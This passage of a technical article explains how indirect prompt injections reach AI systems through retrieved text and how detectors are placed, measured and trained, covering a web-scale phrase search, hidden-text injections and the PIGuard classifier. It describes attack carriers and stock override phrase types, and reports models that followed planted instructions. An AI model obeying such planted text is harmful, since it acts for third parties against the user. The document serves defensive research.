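# Detecting injected instructions in text that AI systems retrieve

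## How instructions in retrieved text reach a model, and where a detector stands

Many AI systems rely on text that strangers wrote. An email assistant reads whatever arrives in the mailbox, and an agent (a language model that can call tools and take actions) reads hotel listings and reviews when it books a trip. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that a third party plants in such text so that the model follows it as though it came from the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated the attack on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem as one of authority, in which outside text influences what the system does although the text's author has no right to direct it.

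One defence is a detector, a program or model that scores retrieved text for injected instructions and flags any text that scores above a threshold. The detector protects the guarded model, which is the model that does the user's task. Most of the text a detector examines contains no injection. Injections are rare on the open web: *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports confirmed injections on 9,676 pages in a search of 1.2 billion addresses. Email gives attackers a more direct route because they can write to a chosen person. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants.

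### One email's way through the pipeline

Suppose a woman organising an office party asks her email assistant which caterers have written to her and what they charge. One caterer's offer includes a sentence asking AI assistants to put the firm at the top of any list. The request is mild compared with other injected instructions, but the user did not make it and would not want the assistant to follow it.

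The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means that it answers with the help of passages from a document store. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual steps in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. After the email arrives, the system stores it and splits it into chunks, passages short enough to handle separately. Chunk size is a compromise, because a long chunk mixes several subjects and a short one may cut a thought in half. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. All these steps can happen before anyone asks about caterers.

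The question also goes through an embedding model. The retriever compares the question's vector *q* with each chunk's vector *d*, often by their cosine similarity, *q·d* / (|*q*||*d*|), which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. A second model, the reranker, may then compare the best candidates with the question more closely, and the system keeps the top few. The caterer's offer scores well because it is about catering and prices, and the planted sentence is retrieved with it because both are in the same chunk. The calculation doesn't account for who wrote a passage or what that person has the right to ask.

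Finally, the system assembles the model's input from the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and the retrieved chunks. The data position is the part of the input that holds retrieved material. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes the intended division, in which the prompt is trusted and the data is not, whether it comes from documents, websites or tools. The model produces its answer from the whole input, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the injection works, the answer lists the wrong caterer first.

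Agents often retrieve text without using the document store. A mailbox search, calendar lookup or web fetch returns text directly, and the agent adds this tool output to its input before deciding on the next step. This cycle may repeat many times within one task, and each round can bring in text from another unknown author.

### Why the input carries no reliable mark

Database programmers met a similar problem decades ago. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something like a name, and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine receives the command and the values separately and never executes a value. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent defence. A model has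 no separate channel for data. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, which includes any instruction in retrieved text as well as the user's question.

Developers put delimiters around retrieved text, label it as tool output and tell the model not to obey it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these measures as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking from a text's style, and that style outweighs the label when the two conflict, which may partly explain why these measures don't create a hard boundary.

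One alternative to detection is to train the guarded model to ignore instructions that appear in data. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* lists this approach first among the company's protections. Another is to limit what an agent can do. For instance, David C suggests giving a model that reads mail from strangers only the tools one would give those strangers.

A detector requires no changes to the model or the agent, so Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, calls detectors the easiest defence to adopt.

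### Where a detector can stand

A detector can first check a document when the system stores it. It needs to check the caterer's email only once for all later questions, so even a slow detector may be practical. But the user has not asked a question yet, so the detector cannot compare the planted sentence with what the user wants. A false alarm is also serious, since it can keep an email out of every future answer. Web pages that an agent fetches live skip this check because they never enter the store.

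A detector that runs after retrieval checks only the few chunks about to enter the model's input. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation of a software library for such checks, lists this position separately from checks on the user's input, on tool calls and on the model's output. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) proposes a small specialised model for this stage. At least in principle, a detector here can also use the user's question. But the user has to wait for the detector as well as the model, and a chunk may have lost the surrounding paragraphs that would show whether a sentence was an order, a quotation or a joke.

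In an agent, the natural place for a detector is between the tools and the model. Liu studies an arrangement in which the detector screens every tool output before it joins the agent's input. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same position in a coding agent, where the detector scans file contents, fetched web pages, shell output and responses from external tools. A detector placed here can catch injected text that was never in a document store. However, each tool call adds a delay and another chance of a false alarm, so both problems grow with the length of the task.

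A detector can also sit inside the guarded model. Microsoft (2025) describes TaskTracker, which analyses the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Such a detector measures how the caterer's sentence changes those activations. This requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks. The model has also already processed the suspect text by the time the detector runs, so the alarm has to come before the agent acts.

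### What can follow a flag

The bluntest response is to drop the text. According to a Google help page, when a user asks the company's assistant Gemini to summarise several emails and one contains a malicious prompt, Gemini leaves that email out and shows a notice that it excluded some content for security reasons. If every email is suspicious, it blocks the answer. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes the same scheme of blocking, filtering or allowing. The party organiser would lose the caterer's prices along with its planted sentence, though she would at least know from the notice that something was missing.

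When an agent is in the middle of a task, discarding a text can do more harm than leaving a gap in a summary. Liu gives the example of a user who asks an agent to update a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns "Password updated", and PIGuard, a small text classifier, gives this message a score of 1.00, the highest possible. An agent that discards flagged outputs then fails the task, even though there was no attack.

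Removing only the offending passage would preserve the prices. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* allows this, because its check on retrieved chunks can alter a chunk as well as reject it. But the detector must then locate where the instruction begins and ends, which is harder than classifying the whole text with a yes or no. An error in either boundary can leave part of the instruction in place or remove facts along with it.

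Anthropic chose a gentler response for its coding agent. When the detector finds content that looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the system passes the content on with a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. A false alarm does little harm because the agent still has the text. But a real injection also reaches the agent, and protection then depends on whether the model follows the warning or the injected instruction.

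The system can also stop and ask the user, the one person who knows what she wanted. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends this as the last line of defence for risky actions. But answering takes time, and users pay less attention when they are asked often. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of the requests for permission to run commands or change files. Those requests are not injection alerts, but if a detector often raised false alarms, its users would presumably get used to approving those requests too.

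### What the detector is looking for

Injected instructions are sometimes described as anomalies, which can mean either instruction-like language in a data position or text that is statistically unusual, whatever it means. The caterer's sentence is the first kind, since it is ordinary English and would be unremarkable if the user had typed it. A common measure of the second kind is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a sequence of words low probability. A detector based on perplexity may flag a table of part numbers that contains no instruction and miss a fluent planted request. Khodayari and colleagues, who considered several methods for searching the web, accordingly list perplexity-based detection as a separate approach.

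The designers of a detector that looks for instructions still have to decide which ones it should flag. The broadest target is any instruction in a data position. This is the easiest to define without reference to the user, but ordinary mail is full of requests to reply by Friday or read the attachment, so the detector would flag many legitimate messages. Restricting the target to instructions addressed to a machine helps. Khodayari and colleagues used a criterion of this kind when they asked whether a text functions as an instruction to an automated model or agent.

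A detector could have the narrower target of instructions that go against the user's wishes. This is closer to what people fear, and it excludes instructions that serve the user, such as the steps in a manual she asked the agent to follow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) separates the task of finding new instructions in the data from the task of deciding whether to follow them. That decision requires knowing the user's request, and often more. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that a filter between the agent and the outside world often lacks the necessary context, so spotting a well-developed injection becomes as hard as spotting a lie. The user's request may also be too broad to help. If she has told the assistant to read her mail and do whatever it requires, a detector has little to compare the caterer's sentence with.

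The detector might instead look for instructions that the guarded model would follow. Microsoft counts an injection as successful only if the model follows it, and one that the model doesn't follow does no damage. In controlled tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models complied with injections from real web pages at most 8% of the time. But whether an injection works depends on the model as well as the text. The same email may be harmless to one model and effective against its successor, so its correct label can change when the model does.

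These choices affect every published score. If one test counts an ignored instruction as an attack and another counts it as harmless, the same detector can score well on one and poorly on the other while making the same decisions.

### Counting the errors

A detector usually outputs a score and flags any text that scores above a threshold. In a hypothetical test, the same detector runs at two different thresholds on 100 injected and 10,000 harmless texts.

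| Threshold | Injected texts flagged (of 100) | Harmless texts flagged (of 10,000) | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 500 | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 100 | 60% | 1% | 37.5% |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of injected texts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is 90 of 590 at the lower threshold. Raising the threshold cuts false alarms by four fifths but lets 30 more injections through.

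Precision depends heavily on how common injections are. If only about one text in 10,000 carried an injection, the detector at the higher threshold would raise around 100 false alarms for every 0.6 injections it caught. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right, even though TPR and FPR were unchanged.

AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds as the probability that a random injected text scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless. Suppose that all 100 injections score higher than 9,500 of 10,000 harmless texts but lower than the other 500. AUROC is then 0.95, but a threshold that flags only 1% of the harmless texts is above every injection, so the detector detects none of them. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found a gap of this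 sort between how well detectors rank texts and how well they perform at a fixed threshold.

For this reason Liu reports TPR at 1% FPR, the share of injections caught when the threshold lets through 99% of harmless texts. The detector in the table catches 60% of injections at that threshold. A deployment that screens every tool output examines far more harmless texts than injected ones, so its users notice the false alarms first.

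Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high for an agent. Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its harmless tool outputs. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task with 20 harmless outputs would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The published figure also slightly overstates the detector's performance, because researchers can set the threshold on the texts they test, as Liu did, while anyone deploying a detector has to set it in advance.

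## Searching 1.2 billion web pages for known phrases

Test sets can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because their makers choose what share of the examples contain one. Khodayari and colleagues made one of the first large counts of injections on the open web. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), and the search took fifty parallel workers about four weeks.

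### Matching thousands of phrases in one pass

The researchers searched for phrases known from earlier attacks because running a trained detector on 1.2 billion pages would have cost too much. They collected wordings from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations. Typical phrases were commands for a model to ignore its earlier instructions, take on a new role or reveal its input. They then varied the verbs, objects and identities within each pattern to cover near-synonyms, for a total of 3,963 phrases.

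The Aho–Corasick algorithm searches for all 3,963 phrases in one reading of each page, instead of reading the page once per phrase. It first merges the phrases into a tree, in which phrases that begin with the same letters share a branch for those letters. Then it reads the page character by character, following the branch that matches. When no branch matches the next character, the algorithm keeps the longest stretch of recent characters that could still begin a phrase and continues from there, so it never goes back in the page. The running time grows with the length of the page and hardly at all with the number of phrases.

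The search produced 27,860 matches on 20,350 pages. A match shows only that the words are present, so the researchers checked them all. To avoid reading every match individually, they used software to group those with the same phrase, surrounding text and position in the page. Two reviewers labeled a sample of 1,000 groups to learn the usual kinds of harmless match, then applied those labels to similar cases. They also opened representative pages in a browser and read whatever was still unresolved. They confirmed 12,075 injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. The other 57% of matches were not injections.

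That percentage is affected by the researchers' decision to accept every match in an HTTP header without review. Headers are lines of technical information that a server sends before the page and that browsers don't display. They account for 5,408 of the confirmed injections. Of the 22,452 matches in the pages themselves, 6,667 were real and about 70% were false.

The shortcut is probably safe, because Khodayari and colleagues matched the wording of commands, and someone writing a tutorial has little reason to quote a command in a header. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a study for the security firm Signals Corps, scanned the headers of 217 million responses from a later crawl and found that a detector relying on header names instead would wrongly flag 910 sites.

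### Giving an instruction and mentioning one

The false matches came from tutorials, documentation, source-code examples and news articles about prompt injection. Philosophers of language distinguish between using words and mentioning them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with bananas, which have a peel, and the word "bananas", which has seven letters. Similarly, a cook who tells an assistant to throw out the milk gives an instruction, while a waiter who later repeats the story only mentions the instruction.

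The reviewers' final test was whether a text functions as an instruction to a machine, so a text that only described, quoted or explained an instruction did not count. Matching phrases against a list cannot separate the two, because the words are the same in both cases, so the reviewers had to judge by context. A phrase inside a code sample or under a headline about AI security was probably only a mention, while white text on a white background, addressed to any language model that reads it, was probably a real instruction.

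Google ran a similar search on Common Crawl and also found that most matches were harmless, many of them in research papers, educational blog posts and security articles. Its researchers used the company's Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious text fit the document's narrative or seemed out of place, then checked the results by hand.

Phrase matching does even worse on sites for programmers. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched a month of posts on the code-hosting site GitHub for 3,721 phrases. After they excluded output from AI review tools and text by project owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false positives. These included 53 passages of ordinary English that happened to contain a phrase, 29 vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted attacks, and 12 tests of software that filters or detects injections.

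Software that looks at more than exact phrases also has trouble telling mention from use. Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of replies that rebutted hate speech and 23% of those that rebutted misinformation. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but small trained classifiers still react to trigger words. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) reports that one flagged 21% of harmless documents on security topics.

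A weak model might also follow a command that a tutorial merely quotes. Flagging that tutorial would count as a false alarm even though it prevented harm.

### Who plants injections, and why

Site operators wrote 81% of the confirmed injections in Common Crawl. Another 18% came from people who post material on someone else's platform, such as job advertisements or marketplace listings, and 2% from users' comments. Site operators still count as third parties here because they are neither the user nor the developer of the AI system that reads the page.

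To study motives, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 injections found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. Of these, 58% try to disrupt the system that reads them, typically by demanding random numbers or endless repetition. About 27% try to protect the site's content, for instance by forbidding its use in training AI. Another 20% are meant to expose bots. For example, a job advertisement may ask any AI that writes an application to include a telltale phrase, so that the employer can tell an AI wrote it. The shares exceed 100% in total because one injection can serve several purposes.

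The caterer who wanted to be first on the list would belong to a smaller group, the roughly 10% of injections that promote a product, a source or a person. Of these, 48 recommend a job candidate. Only 13 injections try to steal data, and 157 try to get a system to run commands. Many of the people who wrote these texts were therefore defending a website against scrapers, or playing a prank on them, and had no particular user in mind. A detector should arguably still flag a demand for random numbers, since the user didn't ask for any. But a count that includes such texts is a poor measure of how often attackers target users.

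Rare attacks may also be more carefully targeted. On GitHub, Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks in 142.7 million issues (bug reports or requests), pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments. More than half addressed a specific agent the project was running, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, which means the attacker had read the project's configuration first. Nineteen tried to steal secrets such as access tokens.

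The web has also changed since October 2025. Google repeated its scan on several editions of the archive and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security firm Zscaler had found sites with hidden text that steers agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

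### Hidden text, page formats and compliance

About 70% of the 15,387 injections are in places that a browser never displays. Of these, 7,887 are in headers, and the rest are in structured data for search engines, source code comments and page metadata. The other 4,608 injections are in ordinary page elements. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, they could see only 236 of these injections on the screen. Styling hid another 2,703, for example with tiny type or text that matched the background colour. Most of the others were no longer on the page.

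Text hidden from people may not reach a model either. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a test in which an AI system read a mock council page about bin collections containing six planted instructions. The text extractor dropped the two in an HTML comment and an image description. The other four, three of them invisible to a human visitor, reached the system as ordinary page text. Headers reach a model only if the tool that fetches the page passes them on. In Andrews's tests with Claude models, this happened during everyday tasks such as checking whether a site was up. The models did not act on the planted headers by default, but they did in seven of nine runs when the user had told them to follow the site's directions.

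Khodayari and colleagues also tested how often models follow injections from real pages. They drew 100 differently worded injections, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats. They read all 5,200 answers.

| Format | What the model receives | Followed the injection | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words, without markup | 3.9% | 0.7% |
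| Snapshot | A structured outline of the page as rendered | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | Source code and headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers' explanation is that markup shows the model which text is hidden, while in plain text a hidden command looks like any other sentence. They warn that the rates for HTML and raw responses are low partly because some runs failed when these inputs were too long for the model. Failures don't explain the whole gap, since leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, still well below the rate for plain text. This correction is rough because the smallest models failed most often and were also the most likely to comply. If stripping the markup deleted some injections, as it did in Saxton's test, the 3.9% rate for plain text understates the risk from those that survived.

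Models of up to 8 billion parameters followed 8% of the injections in plain text, and the other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. The two closed-source models, one of them GPT-5.4, mentioned the injection in their answer in a quarter of their runs, and the small models did so in about 5%. In six runs a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. Format also affects detectors. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injected web pages, reports that TPR fell by 14 to 16 percentage points on Markdown versions of pages, although they still contained the full injection.

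These compliance rates come from a single task, and each wording counted equally whether it occurred once on the web or thousands of times. They also describe static texts, most of which were not adapted to any particular model. A low rate is weak evidence that a system would resist an attacker who can test messages on it first.

### What the search could not find

A phrase search finds only injections that contain a phrase on the list. It misses new wordings, most other languages, disguised text and instructions inside images. Common Crawl also contains little from sites that require a login, where an agent might be handling someone's messages or orders. A site can also show an injection to AI agents while serving a clean page to everyone else. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot, so some servers already distinguish AI bots from other visitors.

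For these reasons Khodayari and colleagues call their prevalence figure a lower bound, but how far it lies below the true figure is unknown. Nakibly and Babo tried a different method after their phrase search produced almost nothing but false matches. They looked for any text that GitHub hides from human readers, regardless of its wording, and had language models and then people sort the results. They found 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI systems. Two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents, which a list of attack phrases would presumably miss. One can't calculate a miss rate from the two searches because they covered different periods and excluded different things.

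The method also shaped what the confirmed injections look like. Every text in the collection was selected because it contains one of 3,963 phrases, many of them variations on a few patterns, so the collection would look uniform even if injections on the web were very diverse. Khodayari and colleagues replaced numbers and similar details with placeholders, grouped texts that shared most of their words, and found that 54 templates account for 95% of all injections in the collection. The way the texts were selected weakens their conclusion that defenders can achieve a lot by targeting these templates. The finding that 99% of the injections are meant to replace the model's current task has the same weakness, since many of the search phrases are meant to do that.

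Large sites add to the uniformity. Four of the ten most common templates each appear on a single host, and together they account for 2,811 injections, or 18% of the total. One operator can create a common template by putting the same line on hundreds of pages. Another template appears on 1,018 hosts, so some wordings do spread across sites. A filter for the 54 templates would catch mainly what a phrase search already catches, and an attacker could avoid it by rewording.

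A snapshot of the web also over-represents long-lived injections. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. This doesn't show that injections usually last, because the researchers looked back only from pages that still had one in October 2025 and so missed any that had disappeared by then. By January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements had disappeared.

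### False alarms at eight pages in a million

The 9,676 affected pages amount to about 8 in every million. Nakibly and Babo report roughly 13 per million for the same study, but they divide all 15,387 injections by the number of pages in Common Crawl. More than 3,000 of those injections came from targeted searches elsewhere and should be left out of a base rate.

Suppose a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% reads a million of these pages. It catches 80% of the 8 injected pages, or about 6. It also flags 1% of the other 999,992, which is some 10,000 false alarms. Anyone checking the flags would go through about 1,560 of them for each real injection. In general, if *p* is the share of texts that contain an injection, the share of flags that are correct is

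precision = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR).

When injections are this rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so raising the TPR barely helps. A detector that caught all 8 injections would still produce 10,000 false alarms. Cutting the FPR to 0.01% leaves about 100 false alarms, and roughly one flag in 17 is then correct. That assumes the TPR stays at 80%, but such a strict threshold would probably lower it.

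Injections are likely to be more common in a mailbox that attackers have a reason to write to. Job applicants, for example, gain if a recruiter's AI system ranks them higher, and Nakibly and Babo cite research that found injections in about 1% of résumés. The table shows results for the same detector on a million texts in each setting.

| Setting | Injected texts | FPR | Injections caught | False alarms | Correct flags |
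|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | 8 | 1% | 6.4 | 10,000 | 0.06% |
| Open web | 8 | 0.01% | 6.4 | 100 | 6% |
| Recruiter's mailbox | 10,000 | 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
| Recruiter's mailbox | 10,000 | 0.01% | 8,000 | 99 | 99% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, nearly half of the detector's flags in the mailbox are correct, and a person could reasonably check each one. The same detector would be close to useless as an alarm on the open web.

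At an FPR of 1%, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct even if the phrase search missed nine injected pages for every one it found, which would put the true rate at 80 per million. People also don't browse a random sample of the crawl. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites, so an agent that mostly visits those would meet fewer injections, although job and shopping sites had elevated rates even among highly ranked sites.

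Many current detectors have an FPR above 1% on web pages. In *BrowseSafe++*, a small purpose-built detector wrongly flagged between 1.35% and 7.4% of harmless pages, depending on the format. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the lowest rate among the large general models, wrongly flagged about 4% to 5%. A detector with a 4% FPR would raise 40,000 false alarms on the million pages.

By this measure, the crude phrase search did very well. It wrongly selected about 10,700 of 1.2 billion pages, an FPR of roughly 0.0009%, so nearly half the pages it selected contained a real injection. The FPR is this low because the phrases hardly ever occur on pages that have nothing to do with prompt injection. The TPR is unknown because nobody knows how many injections the search missed. A phrase search takes little compute and can narrow billions of pages to a number that a slower classifier or a person can examine,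 as it did for Google, but any injections it misses never reach those later stages.

False positives also outnumber real attacks in later stages of screening. Nakibly and Babo used one language model to screen 4.9 million GitHub items that contained hidden text, instructing it to flag anything doubtful. A stronger model then re-examined the flagged items. After they removed text that came from the projects' own templates, 1,019 items were still labeled "attack". Human reviewers confirmed 32 of them, or 3%. The manual review also found 11 attacks that had been given a different label.

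Small test sets cannot measure error rates as low as the open web requires. A test with 1,000 harmless pages cannot distinguish an FPR of 0.01% from one of 0.1%, because either detector may well produce no false alarms. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester would have to run the detector on about 30,000 harmless pages without a false alarm. For half the flags on the open web to be correct, the FPR would have to be about 0.0006%, and confirming that would take nearly half a million harmless pages.

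## PIGuard and the training of small text classifiers

A text classifier learns from examples, so in principle it can recognise injections that a phrase search misses because their wording is not on its list. PIGuard is unusually easy to study because its developers published the training data and method as well as the finished model. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) describes the first version, and *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the detector's present name.

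### How a classifier learns to score text

Developers need many labeled texts to train a classifier. Li and Liu combined 20 public datasets and some generated texts into a training set of 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. The harmless texts are mostly ordinary requests to chatbots, and the injections include 5,000 entries from a public hacking competition. Attacks in formats such as spreadsheets and log files were scarce, so they used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to generate 435 more in 17 formats.

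Most of the labels came with the datasets, which saves a great deal of work but means that the classifier learns each dataset's definition of an attack. Several of the datasets contain jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around a model's safety training and no third party is involved.

The classifier itself starts as an encoder, a language model that represents a text as numbers instead of continuing it. PIGuard uses DeBERTa-v3-base, a Microsoft model with 184 million parameters that many small detectors share. The encoder splits the text into tokens, puts a special token in front, and computes a vector for each token from everything before and after it. The vector of the front token, *h*, serves as a summary of the whole text. A small added layer turns this summary into two numbers called logits, *z* = *Wh* + *b*, with *z*₀ for "harmless" and *z*₁ for "injection". The score is then

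*p* = exp(*z*₁) / (exp(*z*₀) + exp(*z*₁)),

which always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a half-trained classifier reads the question "Can I ignore this warning?" and produces the logits 0.4 and 2.4. The exponentials are 1.49 and 11.02, so the score is 11.02 / 12.51, or 0.88. The classifier is fairly sure that a harmless question is an injection. Training measures the size of such a mistake with the cross-entropy loss,

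*L* = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)],

where *y* is 1 for an injection and 0 for a harmless text. Here *y* is 0 and the loss is −ln(1 − 0.88), or about 2.1. If the text had been an injection, the loss would have been only 0.13. The slope of the loss with respect to *z*₁ is *p* − *y*, so a confident mistake produces a large correction and a confident correct answer produces almost none. Fine-tuning means making these corrections to the weights of the encoder and the added layer, a little at a time. Li and Liu did this in batches of 32 texts and went through the training set three times.

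PIGuard accepts at most 512 tokens, which is a few hundred words. The usual way to handle a longer text is to split it into windows, score each one and keep the highest score, because a single injected sentence is enough to make the text dangerous. Overlapping the windows slightly avoids cutting an instruction in two. Meta's documentation for Llama Prompt Guard 2, another small detector, recommends splitting long inputs and scanning the segments in parallel.

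Keeping the highest score also adds to false alarms, because each window is another chance for one. A text of 4,000 tokens fills eight windows, so an FPR of 1% per window could become nearly 8% for the whole text. A developer should therefore set the threshold using complete documents of realistic length.

By default, a classifier chooses the class with the larger logit, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 and treats a false alarm as no worse than a missed attack. To aim for an FPR of 1%, the developer scores harmless texts from outside the training set and sets the threshold just above the scores of 99% of them. The developer has to repeat this after every round of training. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) trained the same DeBERTa classifier five times with different random starting values, and the threshold that worked best on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The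 five classifiers performed about equally well, but a threshold copied from one to another could be badly wrong.

### The word "ignore"

Training with cross-entropy favors any feature that separates the two sets of training texts, even one that has little to do with injection. If "ignore" occurs mainly in the attacks, a classifier can easily reduce its loss by flagging every text that contains the word. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. Li and Liu noticed it in ProtectAI v2, then a leading open detector, which flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. The model's attention weights, which indicate how much it uses each token, were far higher for "ignore" than for the rest of the sentence.

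Attention weights are a rough guide to why a model makes a decision, and one sentence proves little. The better evidence comes from NotInject, a test set that Li and Liu built to measure the problem. They began by ranking the words in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless texts by frequency. For each word *w* they then computed the difference

Δ*r*(*w*) = *R*_harmless(*w*) − *R*_attack(*w*).

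A word that ranked 4,000th in harmless texts and 50th in attacks would have a difference of 3,950 and appear near the top of the candidate list. GPT-4o-mini removed candidates that did not seem typical of attacks, and three people with security expertise rated the rest. That left 113 trigger words.

GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless texts around these words: 113 texts with one trigger word each, 113 with two and 113 with three. After a second automatic check, people reviewed all 339. The texts cover everyday questions, technical problems and fiction, and 84 of them are multilingual. They are easier in one respect than the tutorials that confused the web search, because they only use some of the same words as an attack, while a tutorial may quote a complete one.

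The table gives results for some of the detectors Li and Liu tested. PINT is a collection of prompts from the security firm Lakera, and BIPIA is a benchmark of instructions planted in material such as emails and tables.

| Detector | NotInject texts flagged | Other harmless texts flagged | PINT attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 (Meta) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 94.2% | 100% |
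| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 98.3% | 84.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 88.5% | 8.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 96.4% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o as LLM judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 92.2% | 66.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 0.3% | 4.8% | 16.9% | 39.7% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 86.4% | 68.3% |

Prompt Guard 1 flagged 336 of the 339 harmless texts in NotInject. It also caught every BIPIA attack, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy because it flags nearly three quarters of other harmless texts too. Li and Liu describe ProtectAI v2, which classified 57% of NotInject correctly, as close to random guessing. The comparison is a little odd because NotInject contains no attacks, so a program that never flags anything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3, which screens for harmful content in general, came close to a perfect score by flagging only one NotInject text, but it also missed most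 of the attacks.

The two right-hand columns matter for retrieved text. Li and Liu average them in their main results, which gives ProtectAI v2 a TPR of 49% even though it caught hardly any of the instructions planted in documents. Lakera Guard has the same weakness. PIGuard did much better on BIPIA, but had the advantage of training on 558 attacks from that benchmark's training set.

### Retraining against the shortcut

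To find the biases that PIGuard is meant to remedy, Li and Liu gave the trained classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing random combinations of the biased tokens, added these texts to the training data, and trained a new classifier from scratch.

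| Training | NotInject texts flagged | Attacks caught (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets only | 24.8% | 70.2% |
| With 435 attacks in unusual formats | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| With harmless texts as well, retrained from the beginning | 12.7% | 77.4% |

The extra attacks made the classifier better at catching attacks but also more likely to flag harmless texts. Adding the new harmless texts more than reversed this increase in false alarms. Restarting the training was important. When Li and Liu instead continued to train the existing classifier on the new texts, it still flagged 31.9% of NotInject.

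Li and Liu's method, "Mitigating Over-defense for Free", involves some tradeoff between avoiding false alarms and catching attacks. Using 2,000 harmless texts instead of 1,000 reduced false alarms on NotInject to 7.4%, but it also reduced the share of attacks caught to 71.1%. With 500, the classifier caught 80.6% of attacks but flagged 25.4% of NotInject. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on their test sets, which makes the reported results somewhat flattering. Their headline 30.8% improvement over the best earlier open detector is relative. Average accuracy over harmless texts, attacks and NotInject rose from 63.8% to 83.5%, or about 20 percentage points.

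A bigger problem with using NotInject to judge the remedy is that its texts closely resemble the remedial training texts. Li and Liu did not train on NotInject itself, but GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets from the same prompt template, with one, two or three suspicious words in each text. PINT's hard negatives, which are harmless texts that resemble attacks, probably give a fairer estimate of how much the remedy helps. On these, it reduced the false alarm rate only from 12.1% to 8.9%.

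PIGuard is still fast, taking about 15 milliseconds per text in these tests. GPT-4o took nearly eight seconds and was slightly more accurate on average. PIGuard is therefore much more practical for an agent that checks dozens of tool outputs in one task.

### Harmless texts from real users

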